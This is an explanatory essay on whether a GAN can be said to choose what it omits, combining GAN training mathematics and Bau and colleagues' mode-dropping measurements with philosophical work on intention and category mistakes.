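# Does an image generator choose what it leaves out? Intent, knowledge and category errors in descriptions of GANs

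## How a GAN is trained, and the sentence in dispute

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that engineers train together. One, the generator, learns to turn random numbers into images resembling a given collection of photographs. During training, the other, the discriminator, scores images as real or generated. Journalists and researchers often describe the results as if the GAN had made human decisions, saying that it chose, avoided or wanted something. Suppose engineers train a GAN on photographs of churches, its images contain too few people, and someone says, "The generator chose to leave people out." In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) report a real case, in which people took up less of the picture in one GAN's churches than in its training photographs. The dispute is over whether the quoted sentence is true, false,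 or so confused that it is neither.

GANs date from 2014 and were for several years the leading way to make realistic images. They have since been overtaken by diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many passes through a network, and by a close relative called flow matching. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls these two the dominant frameworks. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes GANs as behind the state of the art but still used in industry, partly because a GAN needs only one pass per image. Adversarial training is also used in newer systems. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) used it to turn large text-to-image diffusion models into one-pass generators.

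### From random numbers to an image

A trained generator is a mathematical function, $x = G(z)$. Its input, $z$, is a list of random numbers called the latent vector, and its output, $x$, is an image. In *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, Li and Malik (2018) give a two-line procedure for making an image, which draws $z$ from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and returns what the network computes from it.

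In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) stripped StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, down to its bare backbone and trained it on portraits. Its generator takes 64 random numbers, has about 19 million weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and produces a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 colour values. The church generator also takes only random numbers as input, with no prompt or list of things a church scene ought to contain.

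Goodfellow (2017), the method's lead inventor, describes the generator in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* as "simply a differentiable function". Differentiable means, roughly, that we can use calculus to work out how much a tiny change in any weight changes the image, and training depends on this.

### The objective and the training loop

Engineers start with random weights, so the first images are noise. The discriminator, $D$, takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is a real photograph. The original objective ties the two networks together through a single quantity, $V$:

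$$V = \underset{x \text{ from } p_{\text{data}}}{\text{average}} \, \log D(x) \; + \; \underset{z \text{ from } p_z}{\text{average}} \, \log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr)$$

$p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real photographs, $p_z$ is the distribution of the random numbers, and each average is over draws from the distribution written beneath it. (Li and Malik point out that the training program can draw only from a finite training set, not from the true distribution of photographs, and that theorists often forget the difference.) $D(x)$ is the score of a photograph and $D(G(z))$ the score of a generated image. Both logarithms are at most zero, so $V$ rises towards zero as the discriminator's scores separate the photographs from the generated images. Training aims at $\min_G \max_D V$. "Max over $D$" means adjusting the discriminator's weights to raise $V$, and "min over $G$" means adjusting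 the generator's weights to lower it.

If one photograph scores 0.9 and one generated image scores 0.2, then $V = \log 0.9 + \log 0.8$, about −0.33. If a change in the generator's weights raises the generated image's score to 0.6, $V$ falls to about −1.02.

One round of training goes like this:

1. The training program picks a batch of photographs, draws a batch of latent vectors and runs the vectors through the generator.
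2. The discriminator scores both batches, and the program nudges the discriminator's weights so that the photographs would score a little higher and the generated images a little lower.
3. The program works out how each generated image would have to change, pixel by pixel, to score higher, and which changes to the generator's weights would push the image that way. It makes a small change in that direction.

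Then the next round starts. Goodfellow preferred to make both adjustments at the same time, while Li and colleagues alternate them. To compare successive versions of their design, Huang and colleagues trained each one until the discriminator had received five million real images.

Step 3 is an application of the chain rule. With $\theta$ for the generator's weights and $J$ for its cost, the correction for a single latent vector is

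$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial D} \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\bigg|_{x = G(z)} \cdot \frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial \theta}$$

Every factor here concerns a generated image, and no photograph appears anywhere. The photographs affect the generator only at second hand, through the weights that the discriminator acquired in step 2. So the generator never receives a training image. It receives gradients, which are long lists of small corrections, and all of them come through the discriminator. (Plenty of information about churches gets through this way, obviously, or the output wouldn't look like churches.)

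Some GANs do take pictures as input. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) describes image-to-image models that turn, for example, a sketch into a face or a satellite photograph into a map. Training one of these models puts dataset images into the generator. The generators in *ROAD* start from the weights of a diffusion model that had already been trained on images. The church generator started from random weights and takes only random numbers as input.

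In practice, engineers usually change the generator's half of the formula. Let $a$ be the discriminator's raw output, before the final step that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The slope of $\log(1 - D)$ with respect to $a$ is $-D$, so a generated image that scores 0.01 produces almost no correction, although it needs more than most. The usual replacement loss is $-\log D(G(z))$, whose slope is $-(1 - D)$, or −0.99 for the same image. Goodfellow says the purpose is to keep a strong gradient for whichever player is "losing" the game (the quotation marks are in the original).

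For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image the score $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x))$, where $p_G$ is the distribution of generated images. Suppose pictures with people made up 10% of the photographs and 2% of the generated churches, and otherwise looked alike in the two sets. That discriminator would score them at 0.10/0.12, or about 0.83, well on the real side of 0.5. The game's theoretical solution is reached when the two distributions are the same. Only then is every score 0.5, and the generated churches contain as many people as the photographs do. $V$ has no term that rewards or penalizes including people, and its solution includes them in full, so their absence means that training fell short of that solution.

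### What is left after training

After training, the engineers keep the generator and normally throw the discriminator away. The generator's weights no longer change, so the same $z$ gives the same image every time (some designs add random numbers at later layers, but these are also input), and nothing carries over from one image to the next.

"Left people out" is an odd description of any single image, because many real church photographs have nobody in them either. Having too few people is a property of the output distribution, meaning how often a trained generator produces each kind of image over many random inputs. One picture can't show this, so Bau and colleagues compared samples of 10,000 images.

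Researchers call it mode dropping when a kind of image in the training data is absent, or nearly absent, from the output distribution. Huang and colleagues distinguish it from mode collapse, where the generator's output has very little variety and, at the extreme, is always the same image. They report that on a test set with exactly 1,000 kinds of image, a GAN with the classic loss and some added stabilisers produced 693 kinds and none of the other 307. With a different loss and the same stabilisers, a GAN produced all 1,000.

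A wider term, learned output bias, also covers milder cases. It means any systematic difference between what a generator produces and a stated reference, such as its training data. People appear too rarely in the church generator's images, which is a learned output bias. Bau and colleagues found that large human figures were missing altogether, which comes close to textbook mode dropping.

### Three things that go by the name "GAN"

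In ordinary talk, "the GAN" can mean the trained generator, the training process that produced it, or a product with people running it. "The GAN took a week" refers to training, and "the GAN made this picture" refers to the generator. "The GAN won't do politicians" most likely refers to a company's rule. Li and Malik make part of this distinction when they separate the model, by which they mean the generator, from the training objective.

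A product built around a generator may involve real choices. Operators pick the photographs, decide when to stop training and can discard images before any customer sees them. Wu and colleagues also describe newer systems in which an outside controller runs an image model several times, checks the results and refines them. If a church-picture service had a filter against people, "they chose to leave people out" would be true of whoever set the filter. But the sentence in dispute is about the generator and has to be true of it. Bau and colleagues measured the generator's output directly, with no filter in between. The engineers had no other way to control the omission either, since, as Li and Malik note, a GAN's designer has no control over which training examples the model ignores.

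### Counterfeiters and police

Researchers have described GANs in terms of purposes from the start. The 2014 paper that introduced them compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters trying to pass fake currency, and the discriminator to police trying to detect it. Later writers have repeated and extended the comparison. Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, add that the criminals get new printers to correct the weight of their notes and that the police then spot a wrong texture near the corners. Cohen and Giryes conclude that "the system has two agents". De Mitri and colleagues leave out the counterfeiters but still say that the generator's goal is "to deceive" the discriminator.

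In his tutorial, Goodfellow uses both vocabularies almost side by side. He describes the generator as a differentiable function and also writes that it "wishes to minimize" its cost. This wording is defensible. Game theorists use "player", "strategy" and "cost" as technical terms, and in a text like this one "the player wishes to minimize $J$" can be shorthand for "the update rule lowers $J$". Read that way, the phrase is accurate and doesn't attribute a wish to anything.

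Many readers will remember the counterfeiter story better than the definitions, but it is wrong in two important ways. Counterfeiters have handled real banknotes, whereas the church generator never had a photograph as input. The discriminator's gradients also amount to an itemised list of corrections, which police don't give a forger after every arrest. Goodfellow saw the second problem and offered an alternative in which the discriminator is a teacher who helps the generator improve, but he added that this cooperative view had so far changed nothing in the mathematics. If the same equations fit both descriptions equally well, they can hardly be evidence that the generator has a forger's motives.

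The counterfeiter analogy is especially misleading for readers of the church sentence. A forger who prints tens but never fifties presumably has a reason, perhaps that fifties are harder to fake. A reader thinking of the forger will tend to assume that the generator has a reason too.

### Intent and intentionality

Intent is the purpose with which someone does something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention lists three forms it takes: an intention for the future, such as finishing a piece of writing by the end of the month; the intention with which a person acts; and intentional action itself. Saying that the generator "chose to leave people out" attributes an intentional action to it and usually implies a further purpose.

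Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, the property of a state that represents something. Despite the similar name, it is different from intention. The belief that a church is old has intentionality because it is about the church. Hopes and fears have it too, and the pictures people draw have it in a derived way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry, the word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the underlying idea is of a mind aimed at its objects like a bow at a target. Intending is one of many mental states with this property, and it differs from beliefs and hopes in its role in bringing about action.

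It is much easier to argue that a GAN represents things than that it has purposes. Someone might hold that certain numbers inside the church generator stand for towers or trees, and that its output depicts churches. Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the generator intended to leave anything out, just as a map can represent a coastline without intending to leave out the lighthouse.

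## What a category error is, and three ways to mean the charge

One complaint about "The generator chose to leave people out" is that it is a category error. Philosophers more often say "category mistake", and they use the term for two different things. Gilbert Ryle, who coined it, meant a confusion about how things fit together. Most later writers mean a peculiar kind of sentence, such as "The number two is blue". The sentence about the generator might have either problem, or both, or might just be false.

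### Ryle's visitor

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) illustrates a category error with a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, then asks where the University is. The University is the way these fit together, and the visitor's mistake is to expect another item of the same kind as a college or a library.

The book's first chapter, *Descartes’ myth*, has more examples. A child watches the battalions, batteries and squadrons of a division march past and asks when the division is coming. A newcomer to cricket can see who bowls and who bats but not whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly how keenly the players do their jobs, and "performing a task keenly is not performing two tasks". Ryle's rough test is that things of the same category can go in one list. A shopper can buy a left-hand glove and a right-hand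 glove, but not a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves.

Ryle's target was Descartes's picture of the mind as a separate thing inside the body, the "Ghost in the Machine". Ryle agreed that physics and physiology alone can't describe thinking or purposive action. The mistake, he thought, was to conclude that a second set of causes, nonphysical but otherwise like the physical ones, must lie behind what people do. To explode a myth like this, Ryle wrote, is "not to deny the facts but to re-allocate them", just as correcting the visitor doesn't deny that the University exists or that the visitor has seen it.

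### Why "The number two is blue" sounds wrong

Nobody has a good definition of the sentences called category mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* entry considers the usual dictionary definition, which is giving a thing a quality that properly belongs only to things of another category. If "properly" means "truly", this definition wrongly includes "Two is odd", which is merely false, because only odd numbers are truly odd. So philosophers and linguists start from clear examples and ask what makes them sound so bad. It is not entirely clear how these examples relate to Ryle's. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Ofra Magidor's 2013 book on the subject calls Ryle's university story a borderline case and praises Magidor for leaving it out.

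One theory is that the odd sentences are ungrammatical. Noam Chomsky proposed in 1965 that words carry features such as "animate" and "abstract", and that "Sincerity admires the boy" breaks a rule because "admire" needs an animate subject. But the rules would have to be absurdly specific. Hebrew has one verb for picking grapes and another for putting on socks, and speakers who use them for dates or gloves make category mistakes, so the grammar would need a feature for grapes. Also, "John said that the number two is green" is a good sentence, while "John said that rides boy the on" isn't.

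For most of the debate's history, the most popular theory was that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless. The philosopher W. V. Quine dismissed this in 1960 as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". One problem for the theory is that "The thing I am thinking about is green" sounds fine if the speaker is thinking about a pen but odd if the speaker is thinking about the number two. A sentence surely doesn't lose its meaning because of what the speaker has in mind. Another problem is that people use category mistakes as metaphors, as in "The poem is pregnant", and according to several theories of metaphor, a sentence needs a literal meaning before it can have a metaphorical one.

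Perhaps category errors have a meaning but are neither true nor false. Timothy Williamson objects that this leads to a contradiction. Let $p$ be the claim that the number two is green, and take the ordinary principles that $p$ is true if and only if $p$, and false if and only if not $p$. If $p$ is not true, then not $p$. If $p$ is not false, then not not $p$. Defenders can give up these principles, which the Liar paradox ("This sentence is false") already gives some reason to doubt, but that is a drastic way to explain why "The number two is green" sounds silly.

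Magidor defends a theory based on presupposition, meaning what a speaker takes for granted without asserting it. Both "George stopped smoking" and "George didn't stop smoking" presuppose that George used to smoke. On this theory, "is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour, and "The number two is green" sounds wrong because everyone assumes that numbers have none. The theory explains why "The number two isn't green" sounds just as bad, since it has the same presupposition, and why "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" sounds much better, since the if-clause supplies the missing assumption. The rival view that category mistakes are just obvious falsehoods is harder to defend, because "2 + 2 = 5" is an obvious falsehood and doesn't sound wrong in this way.

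In *Response to Abrusán, Shaw, and Elbourne*, Magidor (2016) argues that whether a sentence is a category mistake depends on what the people in the conversation take for granted, not on a fixed list of kinds of thing. If a mathematician has just explained that polynomials as well as numbers can be prime or composite, "This polynomial is prime" is fine, although everyone still agrees that a polynomial isn't a number. Magidor also holds that category mistakes are meaningful and have truth-values, and that some are true. Before the theory of relativity, "Space-time is curved" would probably have been a textbook category mistake, even though it was true.

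The book's reviewer accepts what it says about presuppositions but not what it says about truth-values, and asks how anyone could find out, other than by stipulation, that "Two is green" is false. Even so, the space-time example makes it harder to argue that a claim can't be true because it sounds like nonsense, because how odd a sentence sounds depends on what its audience assumes, and those assumptions can be wrong.

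### Three readings of the charge

When someone calls "The generator chose to leave people out" a category error, there are at least three things this could mean.

- On the nonsense reading, the sentence is as anomalous as "The number two is blue".
- On the wrong-level reading, the speaker has credited one item with what belongs to a whole distribution, to training or to people. This is close to the visitor's mistake about the University.
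- On the falsehood reading, the sentence makes perfectly good sense, as "Whales are fish" does, and is false because the generator lacks what choosing needs.

A critic who calls the sentence a category error but means only that it is false is overstating an ordinary mistake. This is a minor fault, but it can make the critic's job look easier than it is. If the sentence is nonsense, the critic can reject it without looking inside a GAN. To show that it is false, the critic needs some account of choosing and some facts about the generator.

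The nonsense and falsehood readings are harder to separate than they look, because on Magidor's view "The number two is blue" is itself meaningful and presumably false. So we should ask whether the church sentence has the special oddness of a category error, and there are tests for that.

### Trying the tests on the church sentence

The presuppositions behind a category mistake normally remain when we deny the sentence, turn it into a question or put it in an if-clause, and the sentence still sounds odd.

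| Form | Church generator | Number two |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | "The generator did not choose to leave people out." Sounds plainly true. | "The number two is not blue." Still odd. |
| Question | "Did the generator choose to leave people out?" An ordinary question, with "no" as a possible answer. | "Is the number two blue?" Still odd. |
| If-clause | "If the generator chose to leave people out, more photographs of people may not help." Ordinary. | "If the number two is blue, so is the number four." Still odd. |

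Some other constructions don't work as tests here. "Maya said that the generator chose to leave people out" sounds fine, but so does "John said that the number two is green". "If generators make choices, this one chose to leave people out" also fails as a test, because its if-clause contains the assumption in doubt, that generators make choices.

People can reject a presupposition by denying the sentence that carries it, as in "The king of France isn't bald, because there is no king of France". An engineer who says "It didn't choose to, it's just a function" may be doing this. But "It didn't choose to" also sounds true on its own, while a similar denial about the number two does not.

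There is also a test that favours the nonsense reading. When a speaker takes something surprising for granted, listeners can object with "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that...", and "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that generators could choose things" is a natural reply to the church sentence. But if the ability to choose were an ordinary presupposition, denying the sentence would presuppose it too. "I have no idea whether generators can choose things, but this one didn't choose to leave people out" would then sound wrong, as "I have no idea whether this can have a colour, but it isn't green" does, yet it sounds all right. So the ability to choose looks more like something the church sentence implies than something it presupposes, and a sentence that implies something false is itself false.

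None of this shows that the generator chooses. "The stone did not choose where to land" also passes the denial test, so the test is evidently easy to pass. Magidor points out that oddness comes in degrees, and that "This rock is thinking about the theory of relativity" is less odd than the same sentence about a number.

How odd the claim sounds also depends on what we call the generator. "The function $x = G(z)$ chose to leave people out" sounds much odder than "The GAN chose to leave people out", although both can refer to the same generator. Livengood and Sytsma, in *Empirical Investigations*, found something similar in a small online survey from around 2017. They asked separate groups whether a machine, a computer or a robot could think, and 26% said yes for a machine, 36% for a computer and 48% for a robot. Yet nearly everyone in the computer and machine groups agreed that computers are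 machines, and everyone in the robot group agreed that robots are. The survey asked about thinking rather than choosing, and each group had only 56 to 75 people, so the exact figures don't matter much. But if changing the noun can change people's answers this much, their sense of what is absurd is a poor guide to what a machine can do.

### The case from Wittgenstein, and from Bennett and Hacker

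A better argument for the nonsense reading starts from how we come to apply mental words. Livengood and Sytsma quote notes that Ludwig Wittgenstein dictated in the 1930s, in which he contrasts "Can a machine think?" with "Can a machine liquefy a gas?" People once had to find out whether a machine could liquefy a gas, but "A machine thinks" seemed to Wittgenstein "somehow nonsensical", as though we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour.

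Wittgenstein returned to the subject in *Philosophical Investigations*, where he wrote that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees, is blind, or is conscious. "A machine surely cannot think" therefore reflects how we use the word "think", not something anyone has observed about machines. Wittgenstein asks us to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, and remarks that one might as well ascribe them to a number. When we then look at a wriggling fly, the difficulty vanishes. *‘Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …’* (2024) stresses that the link to behaviour is looser than a strict implication, so someone can be in pain and not show it. But if there were no pain behaviour at all, the word "pain" would have no application.

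The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker used this idea against scientists who write that brains think or decide. A review of their book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives their verdict that such claims are "devoid of sense" rather than false. Bennett and Hacker call the error the mereological fallacy (mereology is the study of parts and wholes) because it attributes to a part of an animal what belongs to the whole animal. Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, add that it isn't strictly a fallacy, since a fallacy is a bad argument and this error applies a predicate to something it can't sensibly describe.

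A generator isn't part of an animal, so the mereological fallacy doesn't strictly apply to it, but the premise that psychological predicates belong to whole living beings does. The argument about the churches would then run roughly as follows. When a painter leaves the beggars out of a street scene, we know what would count for or against a choice. The painter might rub out a figure, give a reason, or put the beggars in when a customer asks. A generator turns numbers into pixels, and nothing it does could count either way. So "It chose to" and "It didn't choose to" are equally empty, and the denial sounds true only because we hear it as a refusal to talk about the generator as choosing.

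This is a serious argument, and it explains away the most important result in the table, but it doesn't show that it is nonsense to say the generator chooses. We can describe an image system for which there would be evidence of choosing, such as one that drafts a scene with people and a scene without, compares them, and discards one on grounds it can report. That might not be enough for choosing, and the church generator is not such a system. A defender of the nonsense reading can reply that we have merely imagined a different machine. We have, but we also have to imagine a different thermostat to understand "This thermostat contains a clock" when it contains none, and that sentence is false rather than nonsensical.

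Wittgenstein was more careful than the slogan. He asks whether it is false or nonsensical to say that a pot talks, and doesn't settle on either answer. He also notes that we say that dolls think.

### Turing and Figdor on the other side

In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with the question of whether a computer could pass for a human in a typed conversation. But he predicted that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He thought people found the idea impossible because they had seen thousands of machines, nearly all built for one narrow purpose, and took the limits of those machines for limits of machines in general. If he was right, the idea seems absurd because of a hasty generalisation, not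 because of what "think" means.

One reply is that a word can spread by changing its meaning. Computers have "memory", for example, but the word doesn't imply that they recall past experiences as people do. If "chose" came to mean only "produced one of many possible outputs", the church sentence would have a true reading, but it would no longer suggest that the generator had a reason, which is what people were arguing about.

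Carrie Figdor rejects this way out for a different group of cases. Biologists write that neurons predict, plants choose and bacteria cooperate, and in her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind* she argues that they mean it literally, with each verb referring to the same kind of thing as when we use it of people. Her claim is about meaning, so some of the statements may still be false. According to a review also titled *Pieces of Mind*, part of her argument is that the same quantitative models of cognition fit both human and non-human behaviour, and that it is simpler to suppose that the parts of a model stand for the same things in both. In *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Figdor answers the tradition that treats humans as the standard by arguing that we may well learn about minds from the human case without measuring every other case against it. Her chapter on Bennett and Hacker, *The Nonsense View*,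 argues that their criticism fails by its own standards.

Figdor reaches her view partly by ruling out three alternatives, that such talk is nonsense, metaphor or technical usage. The review of *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that she missed a fourth. A plant's "choosing" might be a real capacity that is related to human choosing but is neither the same capacity nor a weaker version of it. Researchers who study animal minds routinely accept differences of this kind.

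Literalism gives little support to the claim that the church generator chooses what it leaves out, even if Figdor is right about plants. Her examples are living things and their cells, and she relies on models of cognition that have proved successful when applied to them. The closest equivalent for GANs is the game in which the generator is a "player", but that game is training, which ends before the finished generator makes any churches. Taking "player" literally would therefore support, at most, the claim that the generator chooses its weights, not that it chooses to leave somebody out of a picture.

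### An omission that isn't in any image

The wrong-level reading is the closest of the three to Ryle, and it doesn't depend on whether a sentence sounds odd. Suppose again that people appear in 10% of the training photographs and in 2% of the generated churches. In a sample of 10,000 generated images, 9,800 have nobody in them, which is 800 more than would match the photographs. The question of which 800 has no answer, because GAN training doesn't pair each latent vector with a photograph that it ought to reproduce, so no particular empty church is one that should have had people in it. The shortage is real, but it is a fact about the output distribution. Someone who searches the images for the one where the generator left the people out is making the same mistake as Ryle's child waiting for the division.

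Another of Ryle's examples fits even better. John Doe can be a friend, an enemy or a stranger to Richard Roe, but not to the Average Taxpayer. Ryle says that as long as Doe thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will imagine an elusive man, "a ghost who is everywhere yet nowhere". An omission that belongs to a set of 10,000 images can produce the same illusion. It isn't an event in any single image, so people may imagine it as a hidden preference behind all of them. The list test gives the same result. Saying that the generator made 10,000 images and also left people out is the same mistake as saying that the shopper bought two gloves and also a pair.

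Engineers could identify a missing person in a single generated image by comparing it with a photograph. They could take a photograph of a church with a bride on the steps and search for the latent vector whose image comes closest to it. If the steps in that image were bare, they could fairly say that the bride was missing from it. But she would be missing by comparison with a photograph that the engineers picked and the generator never received as input, so the generator still would not have left her out.

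A harder objection is that a choice can be a policy, made once and then followed. A painter might resolve at twenty never to paint people again, and then paint empty churches for forty years without thinking about it again. No single canvas would involve a separate act of omitting people, but the painter would still have chosen to leave them out. Ryle could hardly disagree, since he thought it a myth that a ghostly inner act has to precede everything we do on purpose. So the lack of a separate act for each image can't by itself show that there was no choice.

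But the painter adopted the policy at a particular time and could have said what it was. For the generator, the only process that could count as adopting a policy is training, which makes many small adjustments to the weights. A critic who denies that it counts has to explain what choosing requires, and is then defending the falsehood reading.

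## Why generators leave things out

Bau and colleagues found that people, cars and fences were all underrepresented in the generated church images, so a policy against people would have to cover cars and fences too. Another explanation is that GAN training tends to leave gaps, whatever the missing objects are. The evidence for it is good, although nobody has yet traced the missing people to a single cause.

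### Counting beds and curtains

Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network, a program that labels every pixel with one of 336 object classes, such as "bed", "curtain" or "person". They ran it on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real photographs and compared the area that each class covered. If curtains cover much less area in generated bedrooms than in real ones, the generator underproduces curtains.

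To put the differences into one number, they defined the Fréchet segmentation distance:

$$\text{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ are the average areas of each class in the generated and training images. The matrices $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ describe how much those areas vary and which classes tend to appear together, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if the averages and the matrices both match.

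They tested three GANs trained on the same collection of bedroom photographs. All three designs are old now, but the comparison is still instructive.

| Compared with real bedroom photographs | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another random sample of real bedroom photographs | 5.57 |

The last row shows how much of the distance is sampling noise. Even the images from StyleGAN, the best of the three, were about four times as far from the photographs as the photographs were from each other.

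The gaps also differed between models. WGAN-GP produced too little bed, curtain and cushion. StyleGAN got these about right but produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. These models all learned from the same photographs, so the photographs alone can't explain the differences. Progressive GANs trained on other rooms lacked chairs and stove exhausts in kitchens, and coffee tables and ottomans in living rooms. People are one item in a long list of missing household objects, and hardly anyone would say a model left out the objects because it disliked them.

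Rarity alone doesn't explain the gaps. People were more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator left people out more. Bau and colleagues suggest that a GAN can skip classes that are too hard to generate, which is plausible for people, who vary widely in pose and clothing. They didn't test this, and they leave the question of why a GAN would "decide" to ignore the more common class for future work.

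Counting pixels can wrongly suggest that an object is missing. If a generator drew people badly, the segmentation network might fail to recognise them even though they were in the picture. So Bau and colleagues also looked at individual images. To their surprise, the dropped objects were absent altogether rather than smeared or distorted.

### Working backwards from a photograph

The example of the bride missing from the church steps relied on the assumption that engineers can find the latent vector whose image is closest to a photograph. On a 15-layer Progressive GAN, a direct search for that vector did badly even when the target was an image the generator had produced, which meant an exact match existed. If a person is missing from the image such a search finds, the cause could be the search rather than the generator.

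Bau and colleagues got around this with a method they call layer inversion. A generator is a chain of layers, each working on the output of the one before, so they cut the chain in two:

$$G(z) = G_f(r), \qquad r = g_n(\cdots g_1(z))$$

The early layers $g_1, \ldots, g_n$ turn the latent vector $z$ into an intermediate array of numbers, $r$, and the later layers, $G_f$, turn $r$ into an image. The search is for an $r$ instead of a $z$, which is easier because there are fewer layers to work back through. The later layers can make every image that the whole generator can make, so if no $r$ produces a large human figure, no $z$ does either.

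The procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers train another network, the encoder, to run the generator backwards. It learns one layer at a time, from generated data for which the right answers are known.
2. The encoder takes a photograph and returns a first guess at $z$, which the early layers turn into a first guess at $r$.
3. An optimiser makes small changes to the early layers' outputs to bring the final picture closer to the photograph, with a penalty on large changes.

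On 100 generated images, this recovered the originals with an accuracy above 99%. It reconstructed real church photographs less accurately, omitting a large human figure from one and the parallel lines of a fence from another.

Someone who says that the generator chose to leave people out presumably imagines that it could draw them but holds back. Layer inversion tests this fairly directly. The optimiser bypassed the early layers and searched for any nearby setting that would make the picture resemble a photograph of a person. If the later layers had an unused ability to draw large figures, this search should have found it. It did not, which suggests that the generator cannot draw them.

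This evidence falls short of proof. The 99% result comes from generated images, the kind the encoder was trained on. A photograph with a large human figure may be unlike anything in the encoder's training data, so its first guess may be poor, and the penalty then keeps the search close to that guess. Some distant $r$ might produce a person after all. Bau and colleagues also say the generators only "partially" skip difficult subtasks. The church images contained too few people rather than none, so this generator evidently could produce people of some sort. "Cannot" therefore applies at most to large figures, and the shortage of smaller ones needs an explanation other than what the generator is able to draw.

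### What it costs to leave out one image in ten

Suppose 90% of the training photographs show churches without people, 10% show churches with people, and a generator makes only images of churches without people. This error can be small or enormous, depending on how we measure it.

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

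With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The order matters. Putting the data first gives the forward KL:

$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{1} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0} = \infty$$

Putting the generator first gives the reverse KL:

$$1 \cdot \log \frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.105$$

Type B's term in the second sum is zero because the generator never makes type B. A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with the average of the two, which here is 95% A and 5% B. It equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.021 + 0.051)$, or 0.036, out of a maximum of $\log 2$, about 0.693.

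A generator with the opposite fault makes A and B in the right proportion, but one in ten of its images resembles no photograph. Its forward KL is 0.105 and its reverse KL is infinite, which are the previous generator's values swapped. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is again 0.036. Roughly speaking, the forward KL penalizes omissions heavily, while the reverse KL does the same for unrealistic images.

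In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Arjovsky and Bottou derived the gradient of the usual generator loss, $-\log D(G(z))$, when the discriminator is optimal. It is the gradient of the reverse KL minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a combination with an "extremely low cost on mode dropping". In the church example, the total penalty for having no people at all would be 0.105 − 0.072, or about 0.033 nats. They take this to explain why GANs make good-looking pictures and leave so much out. Cohen and Giryes also attribute mode collapse to the reverse KL.

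Cheap is not the same as free, however. Here is what happens as the generator begins to make some images of type B:

| Share of type B in the output | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 0.105 | 0.036 |
| 1% | 0.144 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| 10% (a perfect match) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three measures improve as soon as any people appear, and the first 1% removes about a third of the reverse KL. All three are smallest when the generator matches the data exactly. The same is true of Arjovsky and Bottou's combination, which equals twice the KL divergence from the average distribution to the data. Li and Malik point out that any divergence is smallest at an exact match by definition. A generator that could freely adjust its mix of images would therefore include people under all these measures, so something other than the choice of measure must explain why it leaves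 them out.

Goodfellow had already argued that the omissions come from a defect in the training procedure rather than from the choice of divergence. GANs whose loss approximates the forward KL also produce only a few kinds of image. The reverse KL favours as many kinds as the network has room for, but real GANs often produce far fewer.

The divergence does matter if the generator is too small to fit the data. In Goodfellow's illustration, the data form two separate humps, but the model can produce only a single bell curve. Minimising the forward KL stretches the curve over both humps and the empty space between them. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one hump and misses the other. The curve can end up on either hump because each is a local minimum, where any small change to the curve increases the divergence. Someone who saw only the finished curve might wrongly infer that the model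 preferred that hump.

### Why the missing images have no pull

In the church example, the best possible discriminator gives type A a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or 0.47, and type B a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0), which is 1. An image with people in it would get full marks. The trouble is that the generator's correction is an average over its own images:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \underset{z}{\text{average}} \; \bigl[-\nabla_\theta \log D(G_\theta(z))\bigr]$$

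If all 64 images in a batch show empty churches, the average has 64 terms, and each gives a small change that would make an empty church score higher. The discriminator would score a church with people very highly, but the average has no term for one because the generator didn't produce any.

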